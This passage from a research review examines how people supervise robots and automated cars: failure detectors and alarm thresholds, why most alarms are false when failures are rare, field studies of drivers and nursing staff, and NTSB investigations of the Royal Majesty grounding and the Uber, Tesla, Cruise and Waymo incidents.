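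*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, which checks whether a robot's successive plans agree. The robot's policy plans several movements ahead but makes a new plan before it has finished the old one, so the plans overlap. If one plan passes an obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, the failure score goes up. This works well for erratic behaviour, but in tests where most failures involved steadily doing the wrong thing, it caught only 44% of failures.

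Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model that checks for lack of progress, and together the two caught 93%. The model they used in 2024 took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is fast enough when a robot has stalled but too slow when it is tipping a pan off a stove.

#### Setting the threshold

A score triggers an alarm only when it crosses a threshold. Researchers compute scores for a set of successful runs and set the threshold so that few of those runs, say 5%, would have triggered the alarm. SAFE and FAIL-Detect let the threshold vary during a run, because a score that is normal during a grasp may be abnormal while the arm is carrying something.

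The statistical method behind this, conformal prediction, guarantees that the false-alarm rate on new successful runs stays at or below the chosen level. The guarantee holds only if the new runs come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. It doesn't cover the share of failures caught, because no failed runs were used to set the threshold.

Suppose the scores of successful runs follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 13.3 then gives false alarms on 5% of successful runs. The robot moves to a more cluttered kitchen, where it still succeeds but every score rises by 3. The same threshold now gives false alarms on 44% of successful runs.

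Something similar happened in one of Sentinel's simulated tests, in which robots closed a box. Three simpler detectors, which measured how familiar the scene looked, raised no alarm on at least 95% of successful runs with ordinary boxes. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, they flagged every successful run. Sentinel's consistency check raised no alarm on 93% of those runs, presumably because a robot can act consistently in an unfamiliar scene.

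Xu and colleagues had a similar problem on real robots when they crumpled the towel that the robot had to fold, or used a towel of a new colour. Most of their methods did worse with thresholds set under familiar conditions, and some flagged nearly every run. The researchers suggest that some of these alarms were reasonable, because the robot often succeeded slowly or jerkily. A householder who finds a neatly folded towel would probably still consider the alarm a mistake.

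Drift can also delay or suppress warnings. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent both problems by adding runs with clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. For one policy on a real robot, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54, which was still poor because flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73. For a second policy, it rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging every run.

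This matters for novices because every home is a new environment. To recalibrate a detector, someone has to collect runs in that home and correctly judge which ones succeeded, which novices find hard to do.

### One person, several robots

If a detector is good enough, nobody has to watch each robot all the time. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on this idea. Its detector, FLOAT, compares the current run with recorded demonstrations of the task and measures the distance to the nearest one. When the distance crosses a threshold, the system queues a request for help, and it assigns the oldest request to a free operator. The robot can also return to an earlier position while the operator repairs the scene, for example by picking up spilled marbles.

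In one trial, three robots in three different settings folded towels simultaneously in 20-minute rounds. The system collected more than twice as much human correction in that time as with a single robot. The researchers wanted these corrections for further training, so they counted a busy operator as a good sign, whereas a care home would probably prefer that its staff rarely had to step in.

Yu and colleagues report that FLOAT's balanced accuracy averaged nearly 95% over four tasks. In a separate comparison in the same paper, it scored 95% for pouring marbles but only 80% for hanging up a mug. Even with perfect scores on the other two tasks, its average would be below 94%, so the two sets of results presumably come from different runs. In the mug task, FLOAT caught 78% of failures and raised no alarm on 82% of successes, which is not much better than Gemini's average on FailBench.

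FLOAT's mistakes also affect the queue of requests for the operator's help. It raised a false alarm when a robot took unusually long to grasp a mug, though the robot later hung the mug up correctly. While the operator deals with a false alarm like that, another robot's real failure has to wait. In a different run, FLOAT warned of a failure well after it had begun.

ARMADA does the first two of the supervisor's six steps, looking and noticing. The operator still has to do the other four, without having seen what led up to the alarm. Jiang's novices found these later steps hard even after watching the whole mission.

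### Why most alarms are false

When failures are rare, most of a detector's alarms are false, just as most of the operator's stops were needless in the patrol example. Suppose a robot fails in 20 of 1,000 attempts, and a detector judges 77% of failures and 77% of successes correctly. It catches about 15 failures and misses about five. It also flags 23% of the 980 successes, or about 225, so only about one alarm in 16 is real.

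FailBench's 0.77 is an average, so the two percentages need not be equal. The table again assumes 20 failures in 1,000 attempts, and shows how much the balance between the two percentages matters.

| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% of failures and 77% of successes correct | 15 | 225 | 5 | 6% |
| 90% of failures and 66% of successes, as for GPT-5 in *OSCAR* | 18 | 333 | 2 | 5% |
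| The reverse: 66% of failures and 90% of successes | 13 | 98 | 7 | 12% |
| 93% of both, close to GPT-6 Astra on the low-cost arm | 19 | 69 | 1 | 21% |

The formula for the pausing tunnel robot applies here too. If 2% of attempts fail and the detector catches 77% of those failures, it can flag no more than about 1.6% of successes if half its alarms are to be real. The problem is easy to overlook in the laboratory because a higher failure rate makes a larger share of alarms real. On FailBench, where 54% of attempts are failures, about 79% of the alarms from the first detector in the table would be real.

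Such a detector can still save a lot of work. If each attempt lasts a minute and each alarm takes a minute to check, watching all 1,000 attempts would take nearly 17 hours, while checking the 240 alarms would take four. But only about 15 of those alarms would be real failures, so an operator may well stop checking them.

Acting on every alarm without checking it would not solve the problem. Kwon and colleagues wrote a one-sentence correction for a simulated robot that sometimes failed to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. When they applied it to all 50 attempts, five of the nine failures became successes, but eight of the 41 successes became failures.

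The five missed failures are the hardest for the operator to find. They are among about 760 attempts that set off no alarm, of which only one in 165 failed. Someone who checked 50 of these attempts at random would have roughly a three in four chance of finding no failures.

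## Field studies of robots and automated cars in daily use

Field studies follow people who use a robot or an automated car for weeks. These people have other things to do, and nobody tells them when to expect a fault. The studies can therefore show whether supervisors learn how a machine fails or simply get used to it.

### A patrol robot in a rehabilitation unit

Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, tested a robot that did almost the same job as the one in the night-patrol example. It patrolled day and night for five weeks in a rehabilitation unit for mostly elderly patients, entering rooms 7,656 times. It sent an alert to the nursing staff's phones when its software detected somebody on the floor, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open. Nine nurses and 22 nursing assistants took part, and only two of the 31 had helped to design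 the system.

Staff answered six multiple-choice questions about the robot and its app before and after a hands-on tutorial, and then again in weekly rounds. Each question had five options, so guessing would score about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Staff also rated their confidence in each answer, so that how well they felt they understood the robot and app could be compared with their scores. Nineteen people completed the questionnaire both before and after the tutorial.

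| Average score | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding, explained features | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Felt understanding, explained features | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Tested understanding, unexplained features | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Felt understanding, unexplained features | 0.16 | 0.41 |

After the tutorial, staff were much more confident even about features it had not covered, although their test scores on those features did not improve significantly. The gain on explained features was measured with only two questions, both about the button that staff press to take charge of an alert, so it reflects knowledge of the app more than of the robot.

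The researchers then compared 67 later questionnaires with the number of hours each person had been logged in to the app. Some questions covered features that nobody had explained, mainly how the robot detects a standing person or a closed door. On these, people with more hours felt that they understood more (r = 0.30) but scored lower on the test (r = −0.40). For features that staff had been able to learn about, people's sense of understanding rose strongly with hours of use (r = 0.62), but their test scores hardly rose (r = 0.10, not significant). Gebellí and colleagues suggest that some of the robot's behaviour was counterintuitive and that staff got too little feedback to correct their beliefs.

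This pattern could make faults harder to detect because people who feel sure of a robot have less reason to check it, and people with a wrong mental model will misread what they see when they do check. For example, the robot's software reported a closed door when it could find no path into the room. If a wheelchair blocked an open doorway, a nurse who thought the robot looked for door handles would mistake the alert for a malfunction and might dismiss it without realising that the robot had not checked the room.

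The study measured understanding, not fault detection, so it did not test whether this happens. The robot also reported several kinds of failure itself, such as getting lost, a blocked path or an overheated motor, and told staff what to do. Staff marked each alert as true or false, which can reveal false alarms but not falls the robot missed.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because the analysis treated the 67 questionnaires as independent, although they came from at most 31 people. Only about 15 people answered each round, and not always the same ones, because of holidays and shift changes. By a rough calculation, if the questionnaires carried only as much information as 31 independent ones, the p-value would be about 0.03 for the lower test scores and 0.10 for the higher felt understanding.

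Selection may also explain part of the lower scores. Once someone asked the app to explain a feature, the researchers counted it as explained for that person. The scores for unexplained features therefore came from people who had not asked, who may have been less curious than the rest. The tutorial result avoids most of these problems because it compares the same 19 people just before and just after one session.

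### Drivers who get used to the system

Drivers of partly automated (Level 2) cars are probably the largest group of untrained supervisors. Few have any training in supervising driving software.

For *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, and MIT filmed 14 people who had never used a system like Tesla's Autopilot. Each person received about 90 minutes of instruction and a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot used turning force on the steering wheel as its measure of the driver's attention. If the sensors detected none for some time, a visual reminder appeared. If the driver did not respond, sounds followed, and finally the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

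Between the first and fourth weeks, the estimated rate of reminders that stopped at the first stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of those that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Around the first-stage reminders, the share of time that drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Drivers also looked away from the road more, and after a reminder ended they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner than in the first week. They had learned how long they could do something else before the reminders escalated, but this would not help them predict when the car might steer badly.

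Many of the reminders were false alarms from the driver's point of view. In 52% of the first-stage cases with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel, but the sensors registered only turning force. Drivers who repeatedly get such reminders may start to treat them as a formality. In 126 cases, drivers silenced a reminder by nudging the wheel with a knee or another body part.

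In a study of 14 people, one unusual driver can distort the results. Four drivers caused all 16 lockouts, and one of them caused 12. The researchers examined only the seconds around each reminder, so they could not tell how attentive drivers were over a whole trip or whether drivers missed any faults.

Results were less uniform in a four-week trial with 29 drivers of a Volvo. According to *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, in the second half of the trial people were more likely to be distracted or to drive hands-free when using the Pilot Assist system than when driving manually, but the pattern differed between the three groups. In one group, distraction did not increase over time because it was high from the start. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that these drivers were distracted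 for more than 30% of the time they used the system.

How much of the driving the car does may also matter. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier trial in which people who often used adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance, looked at or picked up their phones more as they grew familiar with it. But unlike people whose car also steered, they were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel than when driving manually.

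*Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) used four sets of recordings of everyday driving. It found that drivers did other things more often, and for a larger share of the time, when a Level 2 system was active than when it was available but switched off. In older work, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute reports that drivers used to such systems were almost twice as likely to drive distracted when the systems were active. Less experienced drivers showed the opposite pattern and were less distracted with the systems on, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. Drivers new to these systems may therefore supervise the car more closely than experienced users do, then become less watchful as it continues to drive well.

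These comparisons can't establish that automation causes the distraction, because drivers choose when to switch it on. They may do so on an easy road where they would have picked up the phone anyway. AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a project meant partly to find out whether drivers turn the system on because they plan to do something else. The project draws on data from more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months.

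Some evidence points in the other direction. In the experimental part of another project, the AAA Foundation found that drivers had a higher workload with Level 2 automation than without it, perhaps because they were paying more attention to their surroundings. People may supervise more carefully during a scheduled test than on their way to work.

### What takeovers reveal

Recordings of drivers taking back control are more direct evidence of whether they would catch a fault than data on where they look or keep their hands. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) has the largest collection covered here, with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. Many of the recordings came from volunteers using openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, who are probably more interested in the technology than most car owners.

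About 60% of the takeovers had an obvious routine reason, such as a turn, a lane change or a red light, so the number of takeovers is a poor measure of how often the automation fails. Wang and Zhou removed these and the unclear cases, which left 6,206 takeovers that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle.

In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off, but the car could still be in danger afterward. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one in front when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (how long the car would take to hit the one in front if neither changed speed) fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. For takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched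 off.

This shows that even someone who has noticed the problem and chosen the right response can have little time left at the last of the six steps. It doesn't show that the drivers made things worse by taking over, since nobody knows what the automation would have done, and some further narrowing is normal while the brakes take effect.

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger, such as hard braking. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead, and in 97 of those, the vehicle was plainly visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's logged data. The recordings don't show the cause, but these cases look like perception failures that drivers caught. A driver needs no engineering knowledge to see that the car isn't slowing for a lorry, but few household robots will give such a clear sign that they have missed something.

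The task is different when the car alerts the driver that it is giving up control. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) recorded 265 such handovers, about one every 21 miles, by 14 drivers of a Cadillac that allowed hands-free driving. Drivers took over in 2.4 seconds when their hands were off the wheel and in 1.8 seconds when at least one hand was on it. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 16 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds.

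After the handover, drivers looked less at the road and more at the instrument display, apparently to find out what had happened. On average, their gaze took 6.1 seconds to start returning to the road. Looking for the cause is sensible when a patrol robot has stopped in a corridor, but on a motorway it distracts drivers from the traffic.

Interviews can explain why drivers take over, which recordings leave out. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and its more ambitious Full Self-Driving Beta. A keyword count found 138 mentions of users switching the system off because it had failed or they expected it to. Those who expected a failure evidently had a mental model of what the car couldn't handle, though not necessarily an accurate one. An intervention doesn't always indicate a fault, since users also took over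 because a passenger was uncomfortable (28 mentions) or because they enjoyed driving (17).

The drivers in Nordhoff's study were unusually committed supervisors. Nordhoff recruited them through social media and online forums, many of which were for Tesla owners. Of these drivers, 91% were men and 30% worked as engineers. Their answers show what an interested driver can learn from experience, but a typical buyer may learn much less.

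### Signallers who leave the automation alone

Experienced professionals provide a useful comparison. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 British rail signallers who had each worked with the same automatic system for at least five years. The system sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. The signallers watch it and step in when they expect a poor decision. It doesn't display which route it will set next, so they have to predict its behaviour from experience.

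In 24 sessions of 90 minutes each, a researcher noted every five seconds what the signaller was doing. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, including chatting with the researcher. None left the workstation for as long as three minutes. This suggests that they kept checking the machine even though it was reliable, although an observer beside the desk may have encouraged them to stay there.

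Signallers who intervened less than colleagues at the same workstation rated their understanding of the automation higher and trusted it more. How much they monitored the automation made no significant difference to either. In Jiang's tunnel study, people who knew more about robots waited longer before stepping in, which suggests a similar pattern.

Balfe and colleagues asked signallers to rate their own understanding but did not test it. In the rehabilitation unit, users felt they understood the robot better as they used it more, but their tested understanding of unexplained features fell, so a confident signaller could also be mistaken. The signallers' ratings may deserve somewhat more trust, because signallers can predict a route and soon see which one the system sets, repeatedly, for years, whereas a nurse rarely sees how a robot recognises a door.

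Nobody judged whether each intervention was necessary, so signallers who intervened less could have been raising fewer false alarms or missing more poor decisions. The statistics also need some caution, because the researchers compared responses to 19 statements from eight people who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. The two groups differed significantly on seven statements, but these results are closer to one finding than to seven, because someone who agrees that the system is reliable will probably also agree that they trust it.

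### Household robots and cars that ask for help

Researchers studying household robots that do more than clean floors have often had to ask people what they think would go wrong. For *A Taxonomy of Domestic Robot Failure Outcomes*, Cameron, Castle-Green and colleagues (2024) held four workshops with nine robotics experts and 16 members of the public about an imaginary robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher. Participants watched a robot arm stack plastic cups, listed possible failures and debated how likely and how serious each one would be. The researchers conclude that failure is complex and predictable, and that earlier classifications neglect its social and corporate sides.

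Designers can learn from such workshops which failures people care about, but not which ones they would notice. Saying that a chipped glass would be serious is much easier than spotting one in a full cupboard. Participants also can't list failures they have never thought of, which are the ones an untrained owner is least prepared for.

Cameron and colleagues cite research on owners of existing robots who adapt their homes and other connected devices to prevent problems with the robot. This is a sensible way to supervise because it prevents some failures, but it depends on noticing the problem first. Owners can block the gap under a sofa after finding a robot vacuum cleaner stuck there, but they have no reason to change anything if they never notice that it skips a corner.

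Companies that run driverless taxis often arrange supervision differently. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*, which says that they monitor the cars. But Waymo, quoted in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), says that they "are not passively monitoring" and that the car contacts them when it meets an ambiguous situation. The car can also reject their suggestions.

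According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the remote assistants do not drive the cars, and about half of them work in the Philippines. They are trained for the job, including in American traffic rules. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, told Senator Markey's office that its remote specialists likewise can only give information or advice.

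This arrangement largely avoids the vigilance decrement. But if the car's software misreads a junction without detecting any ambiguity, the error can be noticed only by passengers and other people on the road, who are untrained and haven't been asked to supervise.

Requests for help can also arrive all at once. During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars sent so many requests that a backlog formed and waiting cars blocked traffic, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*. If even 5% of 3,000 cars asked for help at the same moment, 70 assistants would have to handle 150 cars.

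Outsiders cannot easily judge how well remote assistance for driverless cars works. In 2026, US Senator Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their remote staff intervene, and his office reports that all seven refused to say. Even if disclosed, those figures would leave out the times a car should have asked for help and didn't.

### The faults that nobody records

Field studies can capture changes that a short experiment can't. Over several weeks, drivers can learn the timing of Autopilot's reminders, which they would have had little chance to do in a 40-minute simulation. No laboratory study had a nurse answering a robot's alerts in the middle of a night shift. But researchers in the field can't control when faults occur, and they usually learn of a fault only when the machine reports it or somebody reacts to it.

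Wang and Zhou's collection contains thousands of takeovers but no case in which the driver should have taken over but didn't. Nordhoff's interviewees could describe only the problems they had noticed. Neither source includes the total number of faults, so neither can be used to calculate a hit rate, the share of faults that people detected.

Such records can make a robot look more reliable when its supervisors miss more faults. Suppose two care homes use the same patrol robot, and it has 100 faults in each. Staff at the first home notice and log 80 of them, while staff at the second log 20. The second home's robot would appear four times as reliable, and a manager who believed this might tell staff that they could safely check it less often.

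An independent check would help estimate how many faults staff missed. Suppose someone reviews the second home's video recordings and finds 50 faults, ten of which (20%) are also in the staff's log. If staff also caught 20% of all the faults, the 20 they logged came from a total of 20 / 0.2 = 100.

The estimate is too low if the staff and the reviewer tend to notice the same obvious faults. If they had 18 faults in common instead of 10, the estimate would fall to about 56, even if the true number were still 100. Neither the staff nor the reviewer would catch silent failures that leave no trace on video.

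Researchers could measure detection more directly by planting harmless faults, for instance by making a patrol robot skip an empty room and recording whether anyone notices. They would need the staff's consent, and staff who know that some faults are deliberate may watch the robot more closely. Waiting several weeks before planting the first fault might reduce this effect.

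## Accident investigations

Accident investigators examine failures that somebody missed or noticed too late, which field studies rarely capture. They can often reconstruct these failures second by second from the machine's recordings. The most detailed reconstructions come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that determines the probable cause of accidents but does not assign blame.

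### The Royal Majesty's silent failure

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a loose antenna cable, which cut off the GPS signal about an hour after the ship left Bermuda.

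The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, without correcting for wind and current. The only signs were a one-second series of chirps and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high. The receiver had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The autopilot had an alarm that sounded when the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. But the GPS receiver was now using dead reckoning too, with the same heading and speed data, so the two positions agreed and the alarm stayed silent however far the ship drifted.

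| Time | What the ship did | What the officers could perceive | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 12:52 | The GPS receiver began switching to dead reckoning | The chirps, then the letters on the display | Carried on as normal |
| The next 33 hours | Drifted west-southwest | The letters, and a second navigation receiver with the correct position | Plotted hourly positions from the GPS receiver |
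| 10 June, 18:45 | Continued on the wrong track | A radar target where they expected the first buoy of the shipping lane | Took it for that buoy without seeing it |
| From 20:30 | Approached the shoals | A yellow light and several high red lights, reported by lookouts | Acknowledged the reports but took no action |
| 21:45 | Continued on the wrong track | No sign of the second buoy | Told the master that they had seen it |
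| Soon after 22:10 | Entered shallow water | Blue and white water ahead, reported by a lookout | Acknowledged the report but took no action |
| 22:20 to 22:25 | Veered, then ran aground | The ship heeling over | Steered by hand, too late |

The officers plotted a position every hour, so they read the display more than 30 times. If each reading had given them an independent 10% chance of noticing the letters, the chance of missing them 33 times in a row would have been about 3%. The readings were evidently not independent. The officers knew what the letters meant, but they were looking for coordinates and apparently read those without noticing the rest of the display. On earlier voyages, GPS trouble had usually set off the autopilot's alarm and made the radar map jump, so they had learned to expect an obvious sign.

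All the officers held the required certificates, and the master had 32 years at sea. None had formal classroom or simulator training on the bridge system, which they had learned on the job. The second officer, who was on watch when the ship ran aground, had learned it in three weeks alongside his other duties. His seamanship could still have saved the ship, because a missing buoy is a warning whatever the screen shows, but he later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

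### A test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator behind the wheel was a paid professional. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she had completed a three-week training programme that covered the system's limitations and jaywalking pedestrians, and had supervised 73 automated runs of the same route. The NTSB ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge as a factor.

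Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and a camera in the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator could perceive | What she did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at 44 mph | The road ahead, at the end of a curve | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian but classed her as a vehicle | The pedestrian, in clear view but to one side | Kept looking down |
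| 3.9 | Predicted that this "vehicle" would stay in the next lane | The pedestrian entering that lane, on a straight road | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back its brakes | The pedestrian, but no alert | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | The alert | Began steering 0.18 seconds later |
| 0 | Hit the pedestrian at about 39 mph | The collision | Braked 0.7 seconds later |

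The software kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change erased its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. None of this was visible from the driver's seat. The car held its lane at a steady speed, as it would have on an empty road. To detect the failure, the operator had to see the pedestrian and realise that the car was not slowing down.

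The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking in time. This estimate looks low, because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. A car that brakes steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would at full speed in the same time. From 44 mph it would have stopped in about 70 feet, so braking hard a little over one second before the impact would have been enough. The operator looked up at about that moment, which left her no time to react.

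Nineteen minutes before the collision, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. She could respond to an alert, but the one in the emergency came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

### A driver who knew the fault

Five days later, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot hit a concrete barrier's damaged crash cushion in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes him as a software engineer at Apple who watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time. His family could not recall whether he had been trained to use it, though his wife remembered someone telling him to keep his hands on the wheel.

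The car was following another vehicle at about 65 mph when, 5.9 seconds before the impact, Autopilot steered left into the paved triangle between the motorway and an exit lane. Two seconds later, with no vehicle ahead, the car began to speed up. It hit the crash cushion at 71 mph. Neither the collision warning nor the automatic brakes activated. A driver looking ahead would have seen the car leave its lane and approach the barrier, but this driver neither braked nor steered. A strategy game was open on his phone, although the phone's records could not show whether he was holding it.

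The driver's family and a friend told investigators that the car had steered towards the same spot many times. The car's data showed two similar events in the previous month, apparently in the same place. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he corrected the steering within two seconds. He therefore had an accurate mental model of this fault, at least in this place, and had shown that he could handle it. Autopilot would have reminded him to hold the wheel only after three minutes with his hands off, far too late to protect anyone from a fault that becomes fatal in six seconds.

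Neither crash is evidence that technical training alone would have prevented it. An engineer and a trained test operator both failed to look, while the ship's officers looked regularly but did not recognise what they saw.

### Remote staff at Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the taxi's software failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of the taxi had hit her and miscalculated the taxi's own position. The software therefore classed the accident as a side collision,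 after which it was programmed to pull over.

Cruise had remote assistants, some of them contractors, but the car pulled over almost immediately, without their input and before they had time to assess the scene. Their training could therefore have made little difference to the dragging. It is uncertain whether they also misread the scene. An internal investigation reconstructed nearly everything else about the accident but, as Fortune (2024) reports, could not establish exactly what they saw.

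More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to Luu's summary of the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation. California's motor vehicle department later suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the dragging at their meeting that morning. Cruise then commissioned the outside reviews.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Four cars with human drivers went past. Meanwhile, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo prompted a remote agent in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the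 stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

The car was right to stop at first, but the remote agent's answer led it to do the wrong thing. Recognising a school bus's signals takes no knowledge of robotics. Waymo trains its remote assistants, but the NTSB's preliminary account does not describe this agent's training or explain why the agent gave that answer. The agent might have had a poor view, misunderstood the question or pressed the wrong button, and each would need a different remedy.

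### Does "complacency" explain an accident?

The NTSB concluded that the Tempe operator's long distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency. Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety in complex systems, argue that "complacency" is a folk label that names the behaviour investigators want to explain without explaining it. If the only evidence that the ship's officers were complacent is that they missed the letters, complacency cannot explain why they missed them.

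Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens reply that complacency is measurable. In the flight task, for instance, the evidence came from comparing groups of people rather than from a single miss. Accident investigators have no such comparison, but they can sometimes still measure how closely somebody was watching before anything went wrong.

In Tempe, a camera recorded where the operator was looking. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, and in the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The camera would have recorded this even if the pedestrian had never been there, so the circularity objection does not apply. The footage also largely meets Moray and Inagaki's demand for proof that an operator checked less often than they should have. The operator's main job was to watch the road, and no reasonable standard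 would allow her to look away for 26 seconds at a time.

The recording does not show that automation was the reason she used her phone. People also use phones while driving ordinary cars, and the NTSB did not compare her behaviour with her manual driving. The agency cites Moray and Inagaki to support its account of complacency, although they object to blaming operators in this way.

The label "complacency" fits the Royal Majesty less well. The NTSB's probable cause begins with the officers' "overreliance" on automation, yet they checked the ship's position every hour. Checking more often would have given them more wrong coordinates from the same GPS receiver. They needed to compare that receiver with an independent source, such as the second receiver or the buoys. Researchers can measure complacency, as Parasuraman and his colleagues argue, but an accident report that uses the word without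 such a measurement gives readers little idea of what to change.

### What blaming the operator can hide

It is true that the Tempe operator should have been watching the road, and that doing so would probably have prevented the death. But Uber had also made several decisions that left her as almost the only safeguard:

- Its engineers had programmed the car to hold back hard braking for one second in an emergency, without alerting the operator. They wanted to avoid violent braking for hazards that did not exist.
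- If full automated braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not use it to soften the impact.
- Uber switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.
- About five months before the crash, it removed the second operator from its test cars.
- Supervisors rarely reviewed the camera recordings, although reviews had already identified 18 operators who broke the phone rules.

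The car already had automatic brakes installed, which do not depend on human attention. Volvo later simulated their performance in 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. With no action from the driver, they avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

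The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes. If it had blamed only the operator's phone use, Uber could have dismissed the operator and put another person in the same position. Uber ended the one-second delay, reactivated Volvo's systems, brought back the second operator and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds.

In its statement of probable cause for the Uber crash, the NTSB put the operator's failure to monitor first. For the Tesla crash in Mountain View, it put the car's steering first and the driver's lack of response second. In both crashes, the automation misjudged the road and a person with a phone did not correct it. The order may differ because the Tesla steered out of its lane, whereas the Uber car failed to stop. But each crash required several failures, and preventing any one of them might have prevented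 the crash, so the facts alone cannot settle which to call the main cause. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, which discusses the Mountain View findings, emphasises interface design and calls for minimum legal requirements.

Press coverage can blame the operator before investigators determine a cause. Two days after the NTSB's preliminary account of the Austin incident, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but the NTSB had not determined a cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. School Bus Fleet also reports that Austin's school district had counted at least 19 violations by Waymo cars, and that the company responded with a recall and a software update in December 2025. The agent's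 mistaken "No" explains why one car drove on in January, but not why the earlier violations happened or why a single wrong answer was enough to send a car past a bus with its stop arms out.

### Missing successes and hindsight

Accident reports are good evidence of how a failure unfolds, how much time an operator has and which company decisions removed other safeguards, but they cannot show how often operators miss faults. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the crash does not show how many faults operators caught on those runs. The Mountain View driver's two earlier corrections are known only because he died after failing to catch a third fault, which led to an NTSB report.

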